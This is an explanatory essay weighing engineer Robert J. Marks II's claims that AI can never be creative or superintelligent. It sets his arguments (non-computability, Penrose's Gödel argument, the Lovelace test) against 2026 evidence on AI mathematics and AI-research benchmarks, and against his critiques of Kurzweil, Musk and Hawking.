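# Robert J. Marks II on AI doom, superintelligence and the singularity

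## Who is Robert J. Marks, and what does he deny about AI?

Robert J. Marks II is an American electrical engineer at Baylor University who has worked on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's chatbots, for more than three decades. He has persistently criticized the idea that artificial intelligence will surpass the people who build it. Marks expects AI to disrupt society, but he does not expect it ever to be creative, to improve itself into something far cleverer than people, or to turn on them. He thinks the enthusiasts who want such a machine and the pessimists who fear it make the same mistake. He makes his case most fully in *Non-Computable You* (2022).

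Marks has a solid standing in the field. He spent most of his career at the University of Washington and moved to Baylor in 2003, according to a review of the book in Gript, an Irish news site. He was the first president of the Neural Networks Council of the IEEE, the main professional body of electrical engineers, and edited the journal *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* from 1992 to 1997, according to his letter offering to lecture for an IEEE society (Marks 2026). This was long before neural networks became dominant in AI. With Russell Reed he wrote a textbook on training them, *Neural Smithing* (1999). He has applied such methods to sonar, radar, forecasting and antennas, and still publishes on using AI to design radio circuits.

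Marks also directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, the claim that a designing intelligence explains features of living things better than unguided evolution does. Biologists overwhelmingly reject that claim. Marks has written for years with the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, one of intelligent design's chief theorists. Their *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017, with Winston Ewert) argues that computer simulations of evolution succeed only because a programmer has built in information about the target. Marks takes a similar view of AI, and when a program seems to produce something new, he looks for the human who put it there.

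He is openly Christian and rejects materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. The last chapter of *Non-Computable You* begins and ends with the phrase "fearfully and wonderfully made", which describes people in Psalm 139. In his letter he offers a lecture on whether the mind is more than the brain, and he counts near-death experiences among the evidence that it is. The reviewer in Gript thought the publisher's interest in intelligent design was "neither here nor there" for judging the book. That seems right for most of the book, since its central argument is about what algorithms can do. Marks says his arguments echo those of the physicist Roger Penrose, who also denied in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that a computer could match the human mind, but looked for the explanation in undiscovered physics rather than in a soul. Marks's anti-materialism does matter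 to the argument in one place, discussed below.

### The terms of the dispute

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, like the one schoolchildren learn for long division. Digital computers work only by executing algorithms. A chatbot, for example, does a very long series of multiplications and additions to work out which word is likely to come next. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a very simple abstract computer (a Turing machine) can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. Marks concludes from this that a programmer could do by hand, with pencil and paper, whatever a modern computer does, though it might take centuries. Something is non-computable if no algorithm can achieve it. Mathematicians use the word for certain problems, and Marks also applies it to joy and creativity.

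Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability, though definitions vary. Torres (2026), in *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, defines it as a system more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

The usual story of how one would lead to the other comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking the German Enigma cipher. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Language Log's *The singularity of stupid* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he expected such a machine to have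 high linguistic ability and to work with the meanings of propositions. Marks denies that a machine could ever handle meaning.

The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms human life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts it will happen in 2045. Some writers, including Torres, use the word for the moment when AI starts to improve itself.

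An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. People in the AI industry take the existential risk from AI seriously. The chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was among those who signed a 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", Michigan Public reported in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025).

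People usually discuss these ideas together, but the risk does not strictly depend on the others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told National Geographic that machine abilities develop so unevenly that there may never be a moment when AGI arrives. A system could fall short of people in many ways and still be good enough at a few dangerous things to pose that risk.

### Four claims

In the closing chapter of his book, Marks argues that AGI cannot creatively evolve itself into a superintelligence, because "true creativity is non-computable". He therefore rejects both the hopeful forecast, in which such a superintelligence ushers in a grand new era, and the fearful one, in which people end up as its pets or slaves.

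His position contains four claims, and they need separate handling because evidence against one may leave another untouched.

1. AI will never be creative or conscious. Marks adds understanding and the emotions, and names seventeen of the latter, from compassion to faith.
2. AI will never become superintelligent.
3. AI will not destroy or enslave humanity of its own accord.
4. AI is a tool, and its dangers come from the people who build and use it.

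Marks argues that machines cannot become superintelligent because improving themselves without limit would require invention, and invention takes creativity, which he thinks they lack. He cites the Lovelace test, a proposed test of machine creativity that he says no program has passed. This is supposed to show that humanity is safe, since a machine that never becomes superintelligent cannot overpower anyone on its own initiative.

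Each of these inferences can fail. Someone might agree that no machine will ever feel grief and still expect one to outdo every human chemist. Warnings about extinction mostly concern what a system can do, and depend little on whether it feels anything. Creativity is harder to classify because it can mean an ability or an inner quality. If it means producing valuable things that nobody has thought of, people can check for it in a machine's output. If it requires some inner quality, they can't, but then it is less clear why a machine would need that quality to become dangerous. Marks writes that creativity, sentience and understanding belong on his list when "properly defined", so his claim depends heavily on how those terms are defined.

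Marks supports his claim in the book that AI is a tool by comparing computers to other machines that amplify human abilities. A bulldozer moves dirt better than a shovel, a calculator multiplies faster than he does, and he can't outrun a scooter. He also argues that recent gains in AI come from people building more of their own expertise into the software. For example, engineers process images before passing them to an AI classifier so that it responds better.

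His rejection of materialism matters when he asks whether a computer made of living tissue might escape the limits of silicon. Researchers at Cortical Labs spread about a million living human neurons over an array of electrodes and trained them to play the video game *Pong*. The electrodes signaled where the ball was, the neurons' signals moved the paddle, and after a miss the neurons received a burst of noise. The rallies lengthened over a long training period. The researchers explained this with a theory that the brain always works to reduce the error between its predictions and observations. Marks replies that any numerical process for minimizing error is algorithmic, so the neurons "are doing nothing creative".

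But the theory covers all brains, including composers'. If the theory and Marks's inference from it are both right, human creativity must come from somewhere other than the brain. The dualist view that Marks sets out allows for this, because it holds that the mind is distinct from the brain. On that view, a human brain grown in a laboratory animal might have no mind, though Marks calls the whole discussion highly speculative. A materialist who accepted the same inference would conclude either that people run on algorithms too or that algorithms can create.

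### The halting problem

Marks borrows the word "non-computable" from mathematics, where it has a precise meaning and some problems are indisputably non-computable. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop.

Some programs obviously stop and some obviously run forever, but for others it is hard to tell. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop if it finds them. Fermat's last theorem is the claim that this program never stops, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. A general halting-checker would have settled the question mechanically, and would do the same for any other conjecture that a search could refute.

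Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. In its modern form the proof is short. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, H. It takes the text of a program P and an input x. It always finishes, and its output is "stops" if P would eventually stop on x and "runs forever" if it would not. Now write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

- It uses H to check what P would do if P received its own text as input.
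- If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
- If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.

D does the opposite of whatever H predicts. A program's text is a string of symbols, so anyone can give D its own text as input. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so it is not a perfect checker. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so faster hardware or a cleverer design won't produce a perfect checker either.

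The theorem rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program and every input. An algorithm can still be right about a great many programs and give up on the rest, and engineers routinely use such tools. The theorem also applies to an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and the impossibility does not, in principle, extend to real machines. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so a program that takes no outside input and has run for more than 2ⁿ steps must have repeated a state and will never stop. This is no practical help, because a single kilobyte of memory already allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

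In May 2024 the Bradley Center's news site reposted an old interview with Marks and summarized his argument as the claim that algorithms can never do anything inherently non-computable (Mind Matters' *AI Isn't Going to Destroy the World (or Save It, Either)* (2024)). That claim is true by definition, so the dispute is over which tasks are non-computable. Turing's proof shows that the halting problem is, but it doesn't address poetry or the design of new technology. It also doesn't show that people can do more than machines. For that, people would have to be able to decide correctly, for every program, whether it stops, and nobody has shown that they can. In his letter Marks compares the limits of AI to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge. Mathematicians have proved that trisection is impossible, but Marks needs a separate argument to show that AI can't be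 creative.

### What he has said since 2020

Marks gives many interviews, so readers can follow his view through the years when language models went from a curiosity to a mass product. He spent January and February 2020 on talk radio promoting a short book that argued the American military should keep developing lethal AI. That August, a podcast host asked him about the fear that such weapons would turn into the Terminator, and he answered that AI will never be sentient or creative. Mind Matters (2020) published the exchange in November.

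ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, the year Marks's book came out. On 1 March 2023, the Fox News host Laura Ingraham asked him about the prediction that whoever owns AI will own the world. According to Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks on The Laura Ingraham Show* (2023), Marks predicted that within ten to twenty years people will recognize the limits of AI and absorb it into society. He said it will make a difference but will not "become sentient and take over the world". His prediction can be judged between 2033 and 2043, although he added that the limits of chat models were already starting to show.

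His evidence was a list of earlier exaggerations about the Y2K computer bug, self-driving trucks putting every driver out of work, and deepfakes disrupting politics. Past false alarms are a reason to discount alarms in general, but they can't show that a particular one is false. Marks may also have changed his mind about deepfakes. An *Epoch Times* article from January 2024, which his letter lists under his name, is titled "The 'Arms Race' for Fake AI Election Content Is On".

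Later in March 2023 he told Fox News that AI is not going to take over and that nobody will be its pet. He said it will be "a tool which disrupts society", with people still in charge. He also said that ChatGPT and similar systems don't tell the truth, aren't creative, don't understand and have a terrible sense of humor.

That November, Marks made a different argument on Michael Medved's radio show, about AI "inbreeding", which he also made in a column for the conservative outlet Newsmax. He argued that models trained on the output of other models degrade and, according to the summary on Mind Matters, always end in collapse. If collapse is inevitable, that would count against an intelligence explosion without relying on any claim about consciousness, and researchers could test it by experiment.

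In May 2024 Marks debated the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan, who sees AI as a potential existential threat. Marks again denied that AI could be creative, understand what it does or be conscious, and said the danger lay in unintended consequences or malicious people (Mind Matters' *Robert Marks & Zoltan Istvan Debate AI and Transhumanism*). Allowing for unintended consequences is a significant concession, since a system can do great harm even if neither people nor the system itself wanted it. In February 2025 the Dutch newspaper *Reformatorisch Dagblad* interviewed him under a headline to the effect that a chatbot understands as much as a toaster.

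In his letter to the IEEE society dated 11 January 2026, Marks writes that language models "are incredible" and that the technology will "change the way we do everything". This is much warmer than his remarks about ChatGPT's sense of humor, though he had been calling AI disruptive since at least 2023. He still maintains, in a summary of his lecture, that AI, "both now and in the future", will never possess emotions, creativity or understanding. He also asks there whether machines will eventually replace attorneys, physicians, computer programmers and world leaders, and whether future supercomputers will surpass human abilities, and he answers no. His answer about attorneys and programmers is a forecast about jobs, which could turn out wrong even if nobody has settled what creativity is.

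## Why does Marks think AI can never become superintelligent?

Marks makes his case against superintelligence in about two pages of his book, under the heading "Can AI Write Better and Better AI Code?" He is answering Kurzweil and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who both took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Set out in steps, his argument against it is:

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
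2. Creativity is not algorithmic.
3. Writing better AI software than one's own programmers wrote takes creativity.
4. So AI can't start an intelligence explosion, and it will never become superintelligent.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. For step 2, Marks writes that creativity is non-algorithmic "by definition". A definition can't be refuted, but this one makes step 3 much harder to defend. If "creativity" means inventing things in a way that no algorithm could, then Marks has to show that better AI software needs that kind of inventing, and that wide knowledge and many attempts aren't enough. He doesn't argue for this separately. He jokes that people write actual AI in Python and super-intelligent AI in PowerPoint, and writes that people can produce code with "never-before-conceived creative content" and computers can't.

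Step 4 also doesn't follow from the first three steps. Even if AI never invents anything, people still do, and Marks points out that their scientific inventions often end up as algorithms. Newton's second law, for example, is a method for calculating force by multiplying mass by acceleration. A superintelligence could be another algorithm that people invent. Programmers already write chess programs that beat every programmer. If the argument works, it rules out runaway self-improvement by AI, but not people slowly building a superintelligence themselves.

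### The debt to Penrose

A more serious argument for step 2 comes from Penrose, whose book Marks says "influenced me greatly". Penrose started from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically to derive theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system could prove G, it could also refute G, which would make it inconsistent. So the system has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

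Penrose then supposed, for the sake of argument, that mathematicians recognize truths of arithmetic by running an algorithm. That algorithm would correspond to some formal system F, with its own statement G. A mathematician who knows that F is reliable can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but F can't prove G. The mathematician can therefore do something that F can't, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not algorithmic.

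The standard reply is that Gödel proved only a conditional: if F is consistent, then G is true. F can generally prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody could tell this by looking at a system complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. Mathematicians make mistakes, so the system that describes one may be inconsistent. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the argument from Gödel as "The Mathematical Objection". Turing gave a shorter answer to it in 1950. He granted that every particular machine has limits, but observed that nobody had proved that human intellects are free of them.

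Even if Penrose is right, that is far from enough to establish Marks's conclusion. People would be better at recognizing certain truths that a fixed formal system misses, but designing a better neural network doesn't obviously depend on those truths. A program can also add G to its axioms to get a stronger system. The new system has its own unprovable statement, which the program can add too.

### The Lovelace test

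Marks judges whether a machine has been creative by a test that Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They were dissatisfied with the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, because it encourages programmers to use tricks. Marks gives the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian teenager so that judges would excuse its poor English and silly answers. The replacement, the Lovelace test, is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything".

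Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions of the original Lovelace Test. A program passes if it produces some output by a process it can repeat (so a hardware fault doesn't count), and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it produced that output.

Whether a program passes depends on what counts as an explanation. Riedl reports the complaint that no program could ever pass, because anyone able to build it could also explain what it did, given enough time. If the program learns, its builder could work out which data led to the output. But if an explanation has to give the reasons for a particular choice, large neural networks pass regularly. Engineers can describe how they trained a network, and in principle they could list every multiplication behind an answer, but they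 often can't explain why it gave that answer rather than another.

Marks gives two different versions of the test. At first, a program passes if its result "cannot be explained by the programmer" or by anyone else who knows code well, which is close to the original test. A few pages later, a program passes if it does "anything outside of what the code was programmed to do", whether or not the programmer can explain it. If this second version is read strictly, no program could pass, because a working computer always does what its code makes it do.

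He applies the test to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. During the match it made a move that experts called ingenious and unlike anything a person would play. Marks accepts that the programmers probably didn't anticipate it. Under his first wording, the next question is whether they could explain it afterwards. They could have given at least a partial explanation, since AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and then searched ahead. Marks doesn't pursue this. He turns to his second wording instead, answering that AlphaGo "was trained to play GO and that's what it did".

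His other example comes from his own work. The Office of Naval Research hired him and Ben Thompson of Penn State to find simple rules that would make a swarm perform a task. In one simulation, "bullies" chased and killed "dweebs" in a closed square room, and an evolutionary search looked for the rules that would keep the last dweeb alive longest. The winning rules surprised both men. One dweeb drew all the bullies after it and led them around the room while the other dweebs huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed it, the rest scattered, and then another dweeb took over the role.

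Nobody had written self-sacrifice into the code, but Marks says the program "absolutely" failed the test, because he and Thompson had told it to search for strategies that prolonged the swarm's life, and it did. His verdict seems right under either wording of the test, because the strategy is easy to explain once you have seen it: a chase in circles uses up time. His verdict on AlphaGo is less secure.

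Marks gives examples of what would pass. Dweebs might start killing lone bullies, though he adds that this will never happen because the code gives them no such ability. AlphaGo might trash-talk Sedol or beat every opponent at Parcheesi, though no player can do the latter because the game involves dice. He also notes that AlphaGo couldn't explain the rules of Go. Today's general chatbots can explain the rules of Go, play a game of Parcheesi and insult an opponent, and nobody wrote separate code for any of these.

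Marks could reply that the models are still doing what their training prepared them for, because companies trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, including the rules of Parcheesi and trash talk. That's a fair point about originality. But their training now covers almost everything people have written about, including how to design AI. A model could fail the Lovelace test on these grounds and still be very good at building its successor.

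### Can a program find a better program?

An algorithm can output any particular AI, so a better AI is not "non-computable" in the way that a perfect halting-checker is. A program is a finite string of symbols, and for every finite string there is a trivial program that prints it. One short program would eventually print every possible AI by going through all strings in order of length. That program takes no insight to write, but it is useless because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of just 1,000 bits and a large language model takes up trillions of bits.

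Marks could fairly object that the machine must also recognize a better AI, which is harder than printing one. Mathematics does limit this. Under Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. Being more capable than today's best AI is such a property, provided that at least one more capable program exists.

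The proof shows that a perfect checker for better AI would also solve the halting problem. Let S be a program that is more capable than today's best AI. To find out whether some program P stops on input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like S. If P stops, the new program is as capable as S. If P runs forever, the new program never starts behaving like S and does nothing useful. A perfect checker could therefore tell us whether P stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every P.

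But improving AI doesn't require a perfect checker. Engineers write a candidate, run it on some tasks for a limited time, and keep it if it scores higher than the last one. An algorithm can do all of this, and Marks and Thompson's swarm search worked in much the same way. Like human engineers, such a search will overlook some good programs and keep some that do well on the tests but badly elsewhere.

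The theory of computability doesn't settle whether a search like this can find large improvements with the time and computers available. Marks and Dembski's point that a search needs built-in information about its target is more relevant, but today's models already start with a great deal of information about how to improve AI, because they have learned from researchers' papers. Marks also writes that the credit for a surprising result belongs to the programmer "who chose the set of solutions to be explored". He may be right, but if engineers set up a search that found better and better AI, there would be an intelligence explosion whoever deserved the credit.

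### AI mathematics in 2026

Marks takes several of his examples of human creativity from mathematics, where he thinks it often comes in a "flash of genius". Penrose got the idea behind a famous 1965 paper while waiting to cross a street. The schoolboy Gauss, asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100, saw that most of them pair up to make 100 (1 + 99, 2 + 98 and so on). The 49 pairs add up to 4,900, and the leftover 50 and 100 bring the total to 5,050.

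Good ideas tend to look obvious afterwards, so Marks suggests judging them by how difficult the problem was, given the thinker's education and experience. His example is Archimedes, who worked out in his bath how to measure the volume of a crown.

AI now solves extremely difficult problems. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. This conjecture from 1859, about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous of the dozens of open problems that, by djbinder's account, AI or people relying heavily on it solved within a few months. In mid-2025, AI had made headlines merely by matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

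OpenAI had already released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of them and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The proof-checking program Lean had verified a complete proof for 42%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, the kind of result one might expect from trying lots of cases. The model failed on the great majority of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, but each result took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

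Some mathematicians do call this work creative. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer credits OpenAI with "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The solutions use a favorite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), writes of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers".

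Marks could point out that the trick was Sauer's. Marks quotes the philosopher Jay Richards, who argues that if creativity were only a matter of connecting past experiences, people would soon run out of ideas to connect. But Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. Marks could add that these models were trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, so by his own standard we should expect more of them. That's reasonable, but mathematicians as a group had the same literature and hadn't solved these problems.

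Marks could also credit Alpöge for the Riemann hypothesis, since a person was involved. That argument is harder to make for hundreds of problems. If the standard is difficulty, AI proofs meet it. The machines may not have had a flash of genius, but they didn't need one to produce these proofs.

### AI research in 2026

Proofs are unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics may not carry over to the AI research that an intelligence explosion would require. The most direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with human experts on eight tasks from AI development, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model or expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, and the same AI coding agent always ran them, with a limit of 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least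 two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of a singularity driven by better experimental judgment alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation.

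They also had an AI labeler sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality, from "Tuned", for a known recipe with adjusted settings, up to "Invented", for work with a structural component not found in the literature. None of them was "Invented". The experts didn't invent anything either, and 92% of their submissions followed known recipes or combined known components. So Opus 5.5 beat experts at part of the work of improving AI, and neither needed to invent anything. That is strong evidence against step 3, at least for improvements of this size.

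Larger improvements may be different. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if it comes to depend on novel ideas. Their tasks gave the models a clear score to aim for. When they withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving.

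Models seem to be worse at that. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level of agreement with the ideas in those papers. Some of the models were small and cheap, and a proposal can be good without matching what people did. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, the ones that matched no human paper did worst. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for another human researcher was 77%.

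The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models completed about two-thirds of what the graders were looking for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

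This is roughly what Marks would predict, and it's the best current evidence for his view. But it shows a weakness in the models of late 2026, while he claims that no algorithm will ever overcome it. It looks like better training could change the habit of settling for the first attempt. Marks's view would gain support if the trend in TasteVal flattened over the next few years, with models still recombining known methods and people still supplying the new ones.

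## What does Marks say against Kurzweil, Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Harari?

Marks devotes two chapters of his book to hype and another to what he calls the AI Church, and in them he names people who he thinks have misled the public. If he is right that no algorithm can be creative, he has no need to rebut them individually on superintelligence, but he also gives other reasons to distrust them. Some of these reasons are good, and quite a few also count against Marks.

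### The hype curve and the filters

Marks thinks new technologies follow a "hype curve". Expectations rise beyond what the technology can do, collapse into cynicism when it disappoints, and settle at what he calls the "asymptote of reality", where people use the technology for what it is good for. The makers of the Segway scooter promised it would replace the car as the car had replaced the horse and buggy, but it was only a modest success. Marks expected AI to face "an extreme plunge" into cynicism, which had not happened by December 2026.

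His own examples show why the curve is a poor guide to the future: at the peak, nobody could have told from its shape which idea would prove useful. Information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication, became such a craze in the 1950s that Shannon complained about the bandwagon, and every cell phone now depends on the theory. Cold fusion became a craze in 1989 and turned out to be worthless.

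Marks likes to cite a *New York Times* story from July 1958, in which the Navy unveiled the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. He writes that we now know this speculation to be without foundation. The Navy was decades too early, but machines now walk, talk, see and write. The ones that talk and write are neural networks, descended from the device in the story.

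Marks also offers twelve "hype filters", warning signs in a news story such as outrageous claims, hedging and conflicts of interest. They work well on bad journalism. When the *Daily Mail* claimed that a machine could turn any thought into text, Marks checked the research paper. Its two subjects were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains, and they had listened to recordings of ten short sentences.

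Marks attributes some of the fear of AI to its packaging. People find nearly human things creepy, so Boris Karloff's monster gives them chills, though an alligator would be more dangerous. That may explain reactions to Sophia, a talking robot with a clear plastic skull, but not why anyone would worry about software with no face.

### Ray Kurzweil

Marks quotes Kurzweil as forecasting that AI will reach human levels around 2029 and that by 2045 we will have multiplied the intelligence of our civilization a billion-fold. He asks what "intelligence" means here. Kurzweil doesn't specify whether it means, for example, instant access to Wikipedia or more creativity, so Marks concludes that the claim "means nothing".

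Marks is right about the billion. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil writes in his latest book that we will extend our minds "many millions-fold by 2045". Without a unit of measurement, nobody can tell whether that is a retreat from the billion.

Marks also complains that Kurzweil's forecasts are too distant to check and that they have failed. These complaints conflict, because nobody could know that a forecast had failed without checking it. For the first, Marks cites Kurzweil's prediction in 2000 that people would cease to be the most intelligent beings on the planet before the next century was over, and points out that we will all be dead by then. For the second, he cites Kurzweil's prediction in 2005 that by 2010 computers would disappear into our clothing and surroundings and write images directly onto our retinas, though he gives Kurzweil partial credit for Zoom.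 *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) has a later example that Marks could have added. In 2009 Kurzweil expected that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty.

Kurzweil has also gotten some predictions right. The philosopher John Searle, a harsh critic, conceded in The New York Review of Books in 1999 that Kurzweil had predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the world chess champion.

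Kurzweil's forecast has a specific and fairly near date. In 1999 he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029, according to Human Life Review. Marks praises Selmer Bringsjord, one of the inventors of the Lovelace test, for challenging AI prophets to bet on their predictions, and says nobody has accepted. But in 2002 Kurzweil had already publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity.

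With three years to go, Kurzweil's forecast looks far better than it did when Marks wrote his book. Chatbots can already pass for people in short conversations, and AI has proved theorems that defeated generations of mathematicians. But the leading models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, and if "human level" means matching people at most intellectual tasks, Kurzweil could still be wrong. Marks's complaint about definitions has some merit, since the verdict in 2029 may depend on which definition the judges use.

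Marks also argues that Kurzweil preaches a religion. At a technology summit in 2019, Marks sat on a panel that responded to a talk by Kurzweil, which prompted Mind Matters' article *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* (2019). Mind Matters reported that Marks has predicted the singularity will go down in history like the homunculus, the miniature human that some alchemists hoped to make. In the book, Marks casts Kurzweil as a prophet, *The Singularity Is Near* as his bible, and superintelligence as his god. The religion's apostle is Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded an actual church to worship an AI "Godhead" and later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Google.

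Kurzweil invites some of the comparison to religion. When asked whether God exists, he said, "Not yet." But showing that people hold a belief religiously doesn't show that it is false. Marks should agree, since he argues in the same chapter that Christianity stands up to scrutiny. The comparison also fits badly with people who think superintelligence is coming and dread it.

### Two quotations Kurzweil probably didn't write

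Marks illustrates what the AI Church teaches by quoting Kurzweil as saying that "consciousness is a biological process like digestion, lactation, photosynthesis, or mitosis". He then revises Descartes to "I lactate. Therefore, I think."

The sentence is almost certainly Searle's. His best-known paper, in the extract on organism.earth, compares the mind's dependence on biochemistry to that of "lactation, photosynthesis, or any other biological phenomena". The mistake may have come from a quotation site such as Goodreads, whose *The Singularity is Near Quotes* lists the sentence under Kurzweil's book. The entry has a stray closing quotation mark and a semicolon after "mitosis", as if copied from a passage in which Kurzweil was quoting someone else.

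It also contradicts what Kurzweil believes. He expects people to copy their minds into computers, which would be hopeless if consciousness were like lactation. Replying to Searle in The New York Review of Books, he dismissed the "biology-centric view of consciousness" and expected people to abandon it as they had other human-centered beliefs. So Marks mocks Kurzweil for an opinion held by Searle, whose arguments Marks uses against AI.

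The second quotation is that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are" and that any problems beyond that are not ours to solve. It appears to come from an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, when he was a teenager. Kurzweil seems to have used it, credited to Yudkowsky, to open a chapter. Yudkowsky later became one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that we may have to get the first machine smarter than us right on the first try, and that this should produce "terrified screams". Marks opens his chapter on the hype curve with a line from Yudkowsky about how easily people think they understand AI.

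Neither slip affects whether superintelligence is possible. But in one of the twelve filters, Marks warns against "citation bluffing", deliberate or inadvertent, and advises checking the primary source.

### Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking

Musk once guessed that AI is probably our biggest existential threat. Marks replies that most people would instead name "thermonuclear bombs riding on supersonic missiles", and suspects that Musk would be stumped if asked for the second biggest. Nuclear weapons would be an obvious answer. Someone can also think that nuclear weapons are the greater danger today and that AI will overtake them. Even if Marks has the ranking right, AI could be second to nuclear war and still be a serious threat.

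Marks's main objection to Musk and Hawking is that they speak outside their "silo" of expertise. Musk builds cars and rockets, and thinks we probably live in a computer simulation. Hawking was a genius in cosmology, but when he warned that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, he assumed that software can be creative. Marks thinks Hawking should have known better. Hawking had given up hope of a final theory of physics because of Gödel's theorems, and his old collaborator Penrose had used the same theorems to argue that minds surpass computers. Marks writes that Hawking "seems to have been unaware" of this work.

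Hawking had in fact answered it in print, in a short chapter in Penrose's *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (1997). He disputed Penrose's views on consciousness and said he felt uneasy when theoretical physicists talked about the subject.

Marks's objection that Hawking and Musk are speaking outside their fields also applies to Penrose, whom Marks relies on. Penrose is a mathematician and physicist who won his Nobel Prize for work on black holes, yet Marks introduces him as a Nobel laureate when citing his argument about AI. Marks also answers Musk with a quotation from George Gilder, a writer on technology and economics who co-founded the Discovery Institute. Penrose and Gilder could still be right, since people outside a field sometimes see what insiders miss, but Hawking and Musk deserve the same allowance.

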